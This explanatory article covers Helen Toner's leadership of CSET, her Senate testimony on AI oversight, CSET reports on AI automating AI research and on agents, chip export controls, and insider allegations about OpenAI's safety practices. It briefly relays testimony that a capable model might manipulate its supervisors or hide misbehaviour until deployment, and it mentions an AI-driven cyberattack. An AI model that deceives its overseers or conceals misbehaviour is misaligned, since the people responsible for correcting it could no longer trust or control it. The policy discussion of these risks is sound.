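# Helen Toner after OpenAI's board: leading CSET and testifying to the Senate in 2024

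## Who is Helen Toner, and what has Toner done at CSET since leaving OpenAI's board?

Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher and the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. From 2021 to November 2023, Toner sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit kept control, and its board could hire and dismiss the chief executive. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a human across most tasks, benefits humanity.

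On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Four of the six directors, including Toner, voted for the dismissal. Most of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and Toner left the board as part of the settlement.

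Toner kept working at CSET while she served on OpenAI's board. The board seat was unpaid and part-time, and CSET had been her main job since 2019, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted when it interviewed her in autumn 2025. Toner said in the interview that on the West Coast she mostly meets people who know her only from the board, while in Washington she still meets people who know CSET but not her name. She said she was the only director with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. She thinks this mattered to the board's ability to make a decision at all, because Silicon Valley could not destroy her reputation everywhere.

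### CSET and its funders

CSET started in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown* both give this figure. The first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Toner joined the founding team as director of strategy and plans. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and had then lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre.

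The funder backed CSET because it thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race, and it wanted them to get better advice. It also worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might bring on regulation too early and do harm.

CSET has about 50 staff, who work mainly on AI, advanced computing and biotechnology. Its analysts work with a data team and in-house translators, and they write for officials and legislators rather than academic journals. For one recent study, they used almost 3,000 Chinese military tenders to find out which companies and universities supply the army with AI. By the time CSET announced that its funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million, former employees had gone on to work at the National Security Council, at the White House science office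 and in Congress.

Most of that money came from Open Philanthropy, which lists two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, bringing its total to about $102 million. It is the only donor above $10 million in CSET's *Funding Policy*. Companies and people with a stake in AI policy also give, but far less. The policy lists Google.org and the Musk Foundation between $1 million and $10 million each; Microsoft, Apple and Scale AI below $200,000 each; and the chipmaker Nvidia below $15,000.

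CSET's dependence on Open Philanthropy has drawn criticism. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), a critique from the left, alleges that CSET in all likelihood steered the Biden administration's October 2022 semiconductor export bans. It ties CSET to effective altruism, a movement close to Open Philanthropy that tries to do the most good with given resources. Fortune (2023) relayed a different complaint from Politico, that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows' focus on long-term risks would crowd out rules that would bind technology companies sooner.

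CSET influenced the export controls, though more narrowly than the Jacobin article implies. Toner told 80,000 Hours that CSET's early research dealt with the machines that make chips, not the chips themselves. She argues that a control works only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines, so withholding them can slow China's chip industry and keep China dependent on American chips. Toner still defends the equipment controls, though she thinks officials have enforced them poorly, and she finds the case for restricting chips more complicated. CSET's research and its alumni in government are evidence of access, but they don't show that CSET directed the policy.

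In response to worries about its donors, CSET says it bases its research agenda on policymakers' questions and its own staff's proposals. It also says that it neither lobbies nor advocates for policies, and it requires employees to disclose outside interests. In CSET's *2023 Annual Report*, Dewey Murdick, then the director, also promised to diversify its funding. The claim not to advocate is slightly at odds with having an executive director who recommends laws to Congress. A partial answer is that CSET has no institutional view, and its researchers may disagree with one another, and presumably with Toner, on contested questions.

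### From strategy to the directorship

Toner kept her post at CSET after leaving OpenAI's board. In October 2024, when The Wire China published *Helen Toner on Setting the Rules for AI*, she was director of strategy and foundational research grants and had just testified to a Senate subcommittee on how AI companies handle safety. According to CSET's *Who We Are*, the grants pay for technical research on basic questions that could bear on AI and national security over the long term. For example, CSET funding supported a study at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory of whether common measures of a machine learning system's reliability predict its real-world performance.

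On 2 September 2025 Toner succeeded Murdick as interim executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She still had the interim title on 22 April 2026, when CSET (2026) announced her testimony to the Senate on Chinese firms' copying of American AI models. CSET's staff page, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as executive director.

CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice* quotes a Fast Company interview in which Toner described her new job as mostly management: helping the analysts, data team, operations and external affairs work together. In a question-and-answer piece for CSET, she said the mission would stay the same, with priority for the responsible use of AI in national security, the AI workforce, and competition with China. She also said that researchers once had to choose between concrete questions about basic systems and abstract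 speculation about advanced ones, but that the technology had changed and they could now often do concrete work on advanced systems. In Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), she said many people in a divided policy debate could support greater transparency.

### When AI builds AI

Both ideas run through the best-known CSET report of Toner's tenure so far. In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop of a day and a half on AI systems that do AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, set out the results the following January. The guests held very different views. Thomas Larsen works at the AI Futures Project, which published a scenario of runaway AI progress; Sayash Kapoor is known for arguing that AI is a normal technology that will spread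 slowly. (Kendrea Beers, the second author, had come to CSET on a Horizon fellowship, the kind of placement that Politico's critics had in mind.)

The participants agreed that companies were already using their newest models in their own research, often before releasing them. Each generation took over tasks that people used to do. One machine learning researcher said a model could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose systems) was using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments for future models. These are anecdotes, and Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

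Participants also agreed on why automation could be dangerous. Researchers would understand less of a process that machines carry out, and faster progress would leave companies and governments less time to notice and respond to a harmful capability. The extreme case is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating pace. Participants differed widely on how likely this is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

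They split over how far automation will go. Some expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, others a slower rise and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups kept talking past each other because they pictured the research process differently, and they describe four such pictures:

- In an explosion, AI does a growing share of the work. It raises productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, as faster research clears each bottleneck in turn.
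- In a fizzle, AI also does a growing share, but each advance yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the steps that nobody can speed up limit the whole. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times faster and no more.
- In an expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they stay central even if research moves very fast.

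New evidence may not settle which picture is right, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist about progress sees poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If AI then automates more tasks, the sceptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that progress will soon stall.

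Participants also disagreed about whether a system able to do AI research could readily do other work. Some thought it obvious that it could do most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could run a factory or develop a drug. If the second group is right, automation inside AI companies will come some time before its effects elsewhere, and governments could use that time.

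The workshop did not settle on firm recommendations, so Toner and colleagues offer options, most of them about transparency. They want better measurements of broad abilities, such as how long a task a model can complete, of specific research skills, and of what happens inside companies, such as the gap between the best model a company uses and the best one it sells. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or directing a research programme, the last skills that full automation would need. Companies could give detailed figures to the government and a more general account to the public. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, and ask lawmakers to consider companies' internal use of their own models, which the European Union's AI Act may not cover outside the EU.

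Participants who had worked in government cautioned that companies already share a good deal informally, and that a strict legal duty could put lawyers in charge of what they disclose. The paper's argument also has a difficulty, since more data will not end a dispute in which each side can reconcile any result with its view. The paper acknowledges this, but maintains that officials would still see considerably more than they do from the patchy information companies volunteer.

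Automated AI research has since become a public political issue. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank where one of Toner's co-authors is a fellow. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* draws on CSET's findings to propose that companies disclose how far they have automated their research and any incidents that result.

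### AI agents

CSET had come to automated research through its broader work on AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions as well as answering questions. It held a workshop on agents in May 2024. That October, in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring, among other things, how much AI companies use agents in their own research.

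The paper treats agency as a matter of degree rather than drawing a line between agents and other software. It describes how "agentic" a system is by four measures: how complex its goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how independently it plans and adapts, and how directly it acts. A chatbot that advises a hacker scores low on direct action, while a system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion from one instruction scores high on all four.

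Agents in 2024 were a long way from that. The organisers asked one to reserve a particular book at a Washington library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Toner and colleagues explained that errors accumulate with each step, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. But by the same arithmetic, modest gains in reliability make much longer tasks possible, and they urged policymakers to prepare before that happened.

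Their proposals cover better testing, technical safeguards and law. Agents could carry identifiers and keep logs of what they do, and users should be able to interrupt them and, where possible, undo their actions. Logs help investigators find out what went wrong, but they also store private information that hackers might steal or companies might sell. Courts would have to work out who is responsible when an agent pursues a user's goal by means the user could not have foreseen and causes harm.

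In a Fortune op-ed in the summer of 2026, Toner argued that current AI policy has a major blind spot, according to CSET's summary. She pointed to an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

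## What did Toner argue before the Senate in September 2024?

On 17 September 2024, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, Toner testified under oath at *Oversight of AI* (2024), a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. It was their sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

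The two senators were drafting a law. Under the framework Senator Blumenthal's office published, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The body could audit them, and people harmed by AI could sue.

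Three of the witnesses had worked for large technology companies. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how people can understand and control AI systems, and had resigned that February. Margaret Mitchell had started Google's Ethical AI team and now worked at Hugging Face. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. Toner, the fourth witness, said she spoke for herself and not for CSET.

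### The case against waiting

In written testimony, Toner (2024) said that people inside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies saw AGI as an entirely serious goal, though talk of it in Washington tended to sound like science fiction or marketing. Many of those people thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Toner did not adopt either forecast, but she asked Congress to treat human-level AI in the next decade or two as a real possibility and to start preparing for it.

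Many of the same people believed that it could end very badly. At the least, such a system would be a powerful tool in the wrong hands. Toner also quoted company leaders who warned of worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25%, and Altman had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Some people meant extinction by this, while others meant humans gradually handing over all control to machines.

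Nobody could say with much confidence how close any of this was. Toner told the senators that there was no agreed scientific way to measure progress towards AGI, compare the abilities of different models or assess their risks. One common method of controlling the systems, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for responses that people approve of. Toner called such methods bandaids that were unlikely to hold up as the systems got smarter. Saunders (2024) explained that supervisors reward a model when it appears to be doing the right thing, so a more capable model might find ways to manipulate them or hide its misbehaviour until the company deploys it.

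AI companies had strong reasons to hurry. Building frontier models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips and data centres, and a company attracts investors and scarce researchers by looking like the leader. With no clear standard for how much testing is enough, Toner argued, the launch date can end up determining how much safety work gets done. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She said incidents at OpenAI had taught her how fragile a company's internal safety checks are when money is on the line.

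Harris told the senators that he had seen similar pressure at Facebook (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). In 2018 the company cut back on viral videos to show people more posts from friends and family. TikTok filled the gap, and by 2024 Facebook and Instagram were promoting similar videos to win their audience back.

Toner argued that the immaturity of AI science, which AI companies often cite as a reason to delay regulation, is a reason to regulate. If nobody knows how to tell when a system has become dangerous, or how to make it safe, the public is relying on companies that answer to investors and fear their competitors. Those companies were building and selling more capable systems without waiting for the science, so if Congress waited, it would be leaving the decisions to them.

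She proposed six initial measures: transparency requirements, funding for research on measuring AI and making it safe, third-party audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability rules. She said Congress should also prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly or slowly as AI advanced. Saunders described how that might work, with developers testing for particular dangerous abilities and stricter requirements applying only once a system has them.

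### How far the argument depends on insiders being right

In her claims about AGI and disaster, Toner was reporting what insiders believe, and they may be wrong. People who think AGI is near have more reason than most to join a company trying to build it, and talk of enormously powerful technology helps raise money. She supported the claim about danger mainly with quotations from well-known figures, which don't show how common the view is among their staff.

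Toner found it jarring that companies could expect so much of their technology and yet not take equally seriously how safe it needs to be and who gets to decide. That is a reason to doubt their judgement whether or not AGI is coming. Her case for urgency depends more on how fast AI advances, as she acknowledged. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said, in Hendrix's transcript, that it depended entirely on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were correct, but was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong, as they might well be.

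Mitchell doubted that AGI made sense as a goal. She told the hearing that she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and that the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" because it neglects the question of which tasks a system is for. In written testimony in *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) called "general purpose" a myth. Developers collect as much data as they can, the data happen to include examples of many tasks, and nobody specifies which of those tasks the system should do. The resulting system is hard to test. The makers of a cancer-detection tool may care most about missing as few cancers as possible, and they can choose a measure to match, but no single measure is enough for a system meant for everything. Mitchell would prefer models built for particular tasks, which people can study and control more closely.

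After conceding that experts dispute what AGI means, Toner argued that lawmakers did not need to settle the question, because companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do more and more of what people do, and seemed to be making progress. Her argument is adequate for the measures she proposed, since a company can disclose its test results without anyone deciding whether the model counts as AGI. It would not be adequate for a law whose duties began at human-level AI, because someone would have to decide when AI had reached that level.

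Mitchell and Toner also differed over how far anyone can foresee what a model will do. Mitchell thinks that careful study of training data would allow good predictions, even about a model that activates weapons and generates false explanations to hide it. She acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their data. In her testimony, Toner quoted a 2023 paper by the researcher Samuel Bowman, who wrote that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as companies invest more. If Mitchell is right, much of the immaturity Toner described comes from neglect, and companies could do a lot about it by examining their data. They will have to keep testing each new model for surprises if Bowman is right.

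Harris thought the senators didn't need to settle when AGI would arrive. His own work was on bias, deepfakes and elections, but he had gone to conferences held by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with hundreds of people who were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity. He found almost no disagreement on policy there, he said in Hendrix's transcript. Both groups wanted liability, licensing, registration and ways to identify content made by AI. Mitchell also wrote that the solutions to current harms and to long-term existential risk were largely the same.

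That is a strong argument for measures that serve both purposes, as Toner said hers did, but it doesn't cover every measure. Labelling deepfakes does little about a system its developers cannot control, and someone worried only about deepfakes has no obvious reason to ask how a company uses its unreleased models.

The immaturity of the science also complicates the case for regulation. If companies can't tell what is safe, regulators presumably can't either, and a law requiring today's tests might entrench bad ones. Senator Dick Durbin made a related point at the hearing, saying that it is tough to regulate an industry you don't understand. Toner's answer was to start with measures that gather information. Disclosure would tell lawmakers more of what companies know, research would improve the tests, and outside auditors could check claims that rest on confidential information.

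This seems right as far as it goes, since Congress can ask what companies are doing without knowing what a safe system looks like. The answer works least well for audits, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it described but cannot say, without better science, whether those tests were good enough. Also, if AGI were one to three years away, as in the shortest forecasts, a government that spent those years learning would have little time left to act.

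### The forecasts two years on

The forecasts Toner reported, that AGI was one to three years away, covered September 2025 to September 2027. The earliest forecasts were wrong. When Toner (2026) testified to the full Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, she still described AGI as something companies were working towards. The three-year forecasts have not yet expired.

Saunders told the 2024 hearing that AGI was plausible in as little as three years. He had been impressed by OpenAI's latest system, o1. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and the company's models had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. At the end of the hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, he put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, but added that it would probably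 take longer.

Saunders gave a 10% chance to a dangerous system, not to a catastrophe. His forecast will be hard to prove wrong, because at those odds it would barely count against him if 2027 passed without such a system. He said the dangers of AGI included cyberattacks that AI systems conduct on their own and help with making new biological weapons. The AI-driven attack on Hugging Face that Toner wrote about in 2026 is a step towards such cyberattacks, but an attack on one company is not a catastrophe.

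In May 2025, Toner quoted the heads of three leading companies to a House subcommittee, in CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*. Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Altman expected AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. Toner summed up their forecasts as two to five years.

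Eleven months later she gave the Senate the same range and supported it with the same quotations, so her later testimony doesn't show whether the three had changed their minds. Both times, she acknowledged that they might be too optimistic. In 2024 she described AGI as AI roughly as smart as a human, but by 2025 she described it as AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, which is harder to achieve.

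By the autumn of 2026, the speed of AI progress had itself become a political problem. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Leicht and Singer (2026) said that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for most institutions, including governments, to keep up. CSET's workshop had also found that companies were handing more of their own research to AI. Toner's claim that human-level AI is a real possibility within a decade or two looks stronger than it did in 2024, though none of this shows that AGI will arrive as soon as September 2027.

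### The China objection

Hawley told Toner that many witnesses had warned the subcommittee over the previous year and a half that the United States must not lose the race to China, and that Congress should therefore do little or nothing. She replied, according to Hendrix's transcript, that people used China as an all-purpose excuse not to regulate. She added that China was regulating its own AI sector heavily and had serious economic problems, and that American export controls had made it harder for China to get advanced chips. Her written testimony concluded that China was far from poised to overtake the United States.

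She also argued that regulation doesn't have to slow innovation. When a rule change made banks bear the cost of credit card fraud, she said, it led to a good deal of innovation in card security. Surveys had found that people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, so rules that made AI more trustworthy could bring companies more customers and more money for research.

China regulates AI, but that does not show that its rules slow its companies down, or that similar rules would be harmless in the United States. The point about trust is also open to doubt, since by Toner's own account AI was already affecting the lives of hundreds of millions of people. Her best reply was that she was asking for very little. Reporting on safety tests costs a company far less than training the model did.

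The objection gained force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that led many American experts to wonder whether the United States was losing its lead. At the hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), the subcommittee's Republican chair, Darrell Issa, said that China had already caught up with the United States after investing at most a third as much. He attributed China's speed partly to theft, and he opposed forcing companies to disclose trade secrets or proprietary data in the name of transparency because foreign adversaries would benefit. This objection was more awkward for Toner than the general one about slowing companies down, because disclosure was central to what she wanted.

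Toner defended export controls at the same hearing. She said access to advanced chips was the biggest advantage the United States had, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). DeepSeek had trained its model on American chips imported in 2023, before the government closed a gap in the rules. It could no longer buy them, and its chief executive had called access to chips his biggest limitation. Toner thought the controls had been a huge success, or at least showed signs of becoming one, despite poor enforcement. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, told the subcommittee that they had been "utterly" futile. In his view, Chinese companies kept advancing through loopholes and third countries while American firms lost markets.

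Which of them was right depends on what the controls were for. Toner told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that November that there had been very little agreement about this. Politicians could unite behind a policy that would hurt China without saying how they would know whether it was working. Her remark makes her verdict from May harder to accept. If the aim was to prevent Chinese companies from building strong models, DeepSeek is evidence that the controls failed. But they may well have worked if they were meant to make those companies build such models later and with fewer chips.

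By April 2026, Toner was describing Chinese companies as fast followers of American ones, and distillation as one of the ways they kept up. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer can buy access to an American model like any business customer, send it many prompts and train on the answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such interactions. OpenAI and Google also reported attempts by Chinese firms.

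Anthropic competes with these companies and decided for itself which interactions looked like distillation. Its count also measures how hard they tried rather than how much they gained. Toner thought that they probably gained something, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so closely. Distillation can spare a developer some of the work of creating training data, but it does not yield the model itself, a file of several terabytes that a thief would have to copy from the company's computers.

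She also told the senators that Chinese AI researchers were innovative, and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if all their progress came from theft. She advised against measures aimed only at distillation, because they could make American products harder to use or divert people from more important work, such as detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks.

The same testimony contains an answer to Issa. The information that matters most to the public and the government includes safety test results and how far a company has automated its research. Toner argued that this overlaps very little with what a competitor would want to steal, such as training recipes, full datasets and the models themselves. Companies could give the more sensitive results only to the government or an auditor. In 2024 she had listed training data among the things developers should disclose. She seems to have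 narrowed that request since, or at least clarified that she does not want whole datasets published.

The 2024 claim was right in that China has not overtaken the United States, but "far from" now looks too confident. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at the frontier at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). This is one person's estimate, and Sullivan has a stake in the question because he served in the White House when it imposed the 2022 chip controls. A small gap does not mean that China is about to pull ahead, because a company that learns from its rivals' products can stay close behind them for years. The frontier is also only one measure, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing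 on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities.

The United States still had no federal framework for regulating AI in April 2026, so federal regulation cannot be the reason the lead is so small. This suggests that avoiding regulation is not enough to keep a long lead, though it does not prove that regulation would be harmless.

The debate has since shifted to whether to slow AI down, as in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). A six-month lead matters much more to that question, because the United States could use it up by pausing alone for a long time, but hardly by making companies report their test results. Toner told Hawley in April 2026, according to CSET, that it was very important for American AI to stay ahead of China's. But she thought that, as things stood, AI itself would win any race between the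 two countries.

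## What did the insiders say about OpenAI, and how well is it supported?

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told the Senate that serving on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She meant the safety checks that a company sets for itself and can change or override. She gave no examples from OpenAI in the written testimony. At the hearing, Senator Blumenthal acknowledged limits on what she could discuss and asked what she had in mind. Toner kept to incidents that the press had already covered, some of which happened after she left the board.

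### Toner's examples

Toner first described the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to approve releases of OpenAI's models in the two companies' products. She said that in the body's early days, Microsoft was planning a very important launch and released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the body's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, had made the same allegation three months earlier in a New York Times report, which the NZ Herald also carried. He said Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard from others that the safety board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then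 did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023. In a statement to Semafor about its chatbot, Microsoft had said its tests in India began in late 2020 and used "earlier models". The company has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

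Microsoft also says, in a description of its safety practices, that the two companies set up the joint board's procedures in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. This is compatible with Toner's claim, because the review may have taken place after the test in India but before the public launch.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes their account of how OpenAI's directors found out. As the director Tasha McCauley left a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

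Toner's claim about India is therefore well supported, although she learned of the test second-hand and is the only source for the figure of tens of thousands. It also closely fits her sentence about guardrails, since Microsoft had a launch to prepare and bypassed a check it had helped design.

Toner's other example for Blumenthal was GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice assistant. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, the day before a Google event that, according to Toner, OpenAI knew might upstage the launch. She said people inside the company had raised concerns that OpenAI could not fully carry out its safety commitments before then. Toner had left the board six months before the launch, so she was passing on what others had said.

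The Washington Post had published those concerns in July 2024. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Both sides agree that OpenAI ran the tests but disagree over whether a week was enough, and people outside the company had little evidence to judge by.

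Toner told Senator Hawley that OpenAI had also reassigned the respected expert who ran its Preparedness team. The team works on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. This too came from the press. CNBC reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to a job focused on AI reasoning, and OpenAI said he would still work on safety. The move is not in doubt, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI neglected safety, since companies reassign managers for many reasons. Toner said only that she worried about what it meant for the team's influence.

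Hawley raised the most serious allegation by quoting Toner's statement from earlier in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. When he asked her to elaborate, she said she would as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She named the Deployment Safety Board as one of the processes she meant, but did not say what Altman had told the directors about it.

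Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey later gave a fuller account in a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. As a director, she was in a position to know first-hand what Altman had told the board. The account does not show whether he meant to mislead the directors or was misinformed.

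### What Saunders saw

Saunders (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that there had been long periods when weaknesses in the company's security would have allowed him, or hundreds of other engineers there, to bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He told the senators that OpenAI valued what it called research velocity and was reluctant to adopt security measures that would make more work for researchers.

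This is first-hand testimony under oath, but there is little public evidence to check it against. When Jan Leike, who had been Saunders's manager, resigned in May 2024, he listed security among the subjects that needed much more of OpenAI's attention. His statement supports the general complaint but not the particular weaknesses. Saunders did not allege that anyone had stolen a model. OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously.

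Saunders also said that OpenAI told customers it would ship a product by a certain date, and that the amount of safety work then depended on the time left and on office politics. The employees' account of GPT-4o matches this. Neither account shows that OpenAI released a model it knew to be dangerous, but a company that works this way may not find out whether a model is dangerous until people are already using it.

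His third complaint concerned the Superalignment team, on which he had worked. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Saunders said its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He left a few months before OpenAI dissolved the team, so he had first-hand knowledge of its struggle for resources but not of its dissolution.

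Farrow and Marantz later found support for what Leike said about resources. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them it actually received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

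Saunders's claim about exit agreements is the best supported. When he resigned, he found that OpenAI gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in the company, and signers could not tell others about the agreement. Vox had revealed the practice in May 2024. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

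OpenAI did not deny that the agreements existed. It said it had never taken back equity that former employees had earned, and would not do so. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about the agreements. The company promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from the agreements they had signed.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but employees deciding whether to speak could not have known that it wouldn't, so the threat could still have deterred them. The agreements also affect how to read the rest of the evidence, because until the spring of 2024 many of the people who could best confirm or contradict the claims about OpenAI stood to lose a great deal of money by criticising it in public.

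The concession met only part of what the insiders wanted. In June 2024 Saunders, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted a promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company already had an anonymous integrity hotline, but the signatories doubted that the people receiving complaints would be willing to act on them.

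Harris told the hearing that someone he met early in his time at Facebook avoided safety teams because success there meant that things didn't happen, which is hard to show in a performance review. Mitchell said that, for the same reason, people who focus on safety and ethics are promoted more slowly than their peers, so they seldom reach positions where they could change a company.

### Altman's assurances

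Hawley read out part of Altman's 2023 testimony to the same subcommittee. Altman had said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, improved the model's behaviour and put robust safety and monitoring systems in place. Hawley asked Toner whether that was accurate.

She said the company's activities could accurately be described that way. According to Hendrix's transcript, she then said, "The question is how much is enough?" and asked who was making the decisions and what incentives were driving them. She explained that a company has to put its commitments into words, and that carrying them out involves many detailed choices. A company can truthfully say its safety team reviewed a product whether it brought the team in when it first conceived the product or handed over a nearly finished version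 a couple of weeks before launch.

Hawley gave Toner an opportunity to call Altman a liar, and she didn't take it. She complained instead that the public could learn very little from his assurances even if they were true. "Extensive testing" might mean a week or six months, and the people who decide how long to test are also responsible for attracting investors and beating competitors to market. Even the test in India does not quite contradict what Altman told the Senate, because Microsoft, not OpenAI, released the model.

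If incentives are the main problem, replacing a chief executive with a more candid one would not solve it, because the new one would face the same investors and competitors. Toner said that people at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules they could point to when they were under market pressure to hurry. Her case for regulation does not depend on proving that Altman lied, though dishonesty would make the problem worse by depriving the board of the information it needs to resist that pressure.

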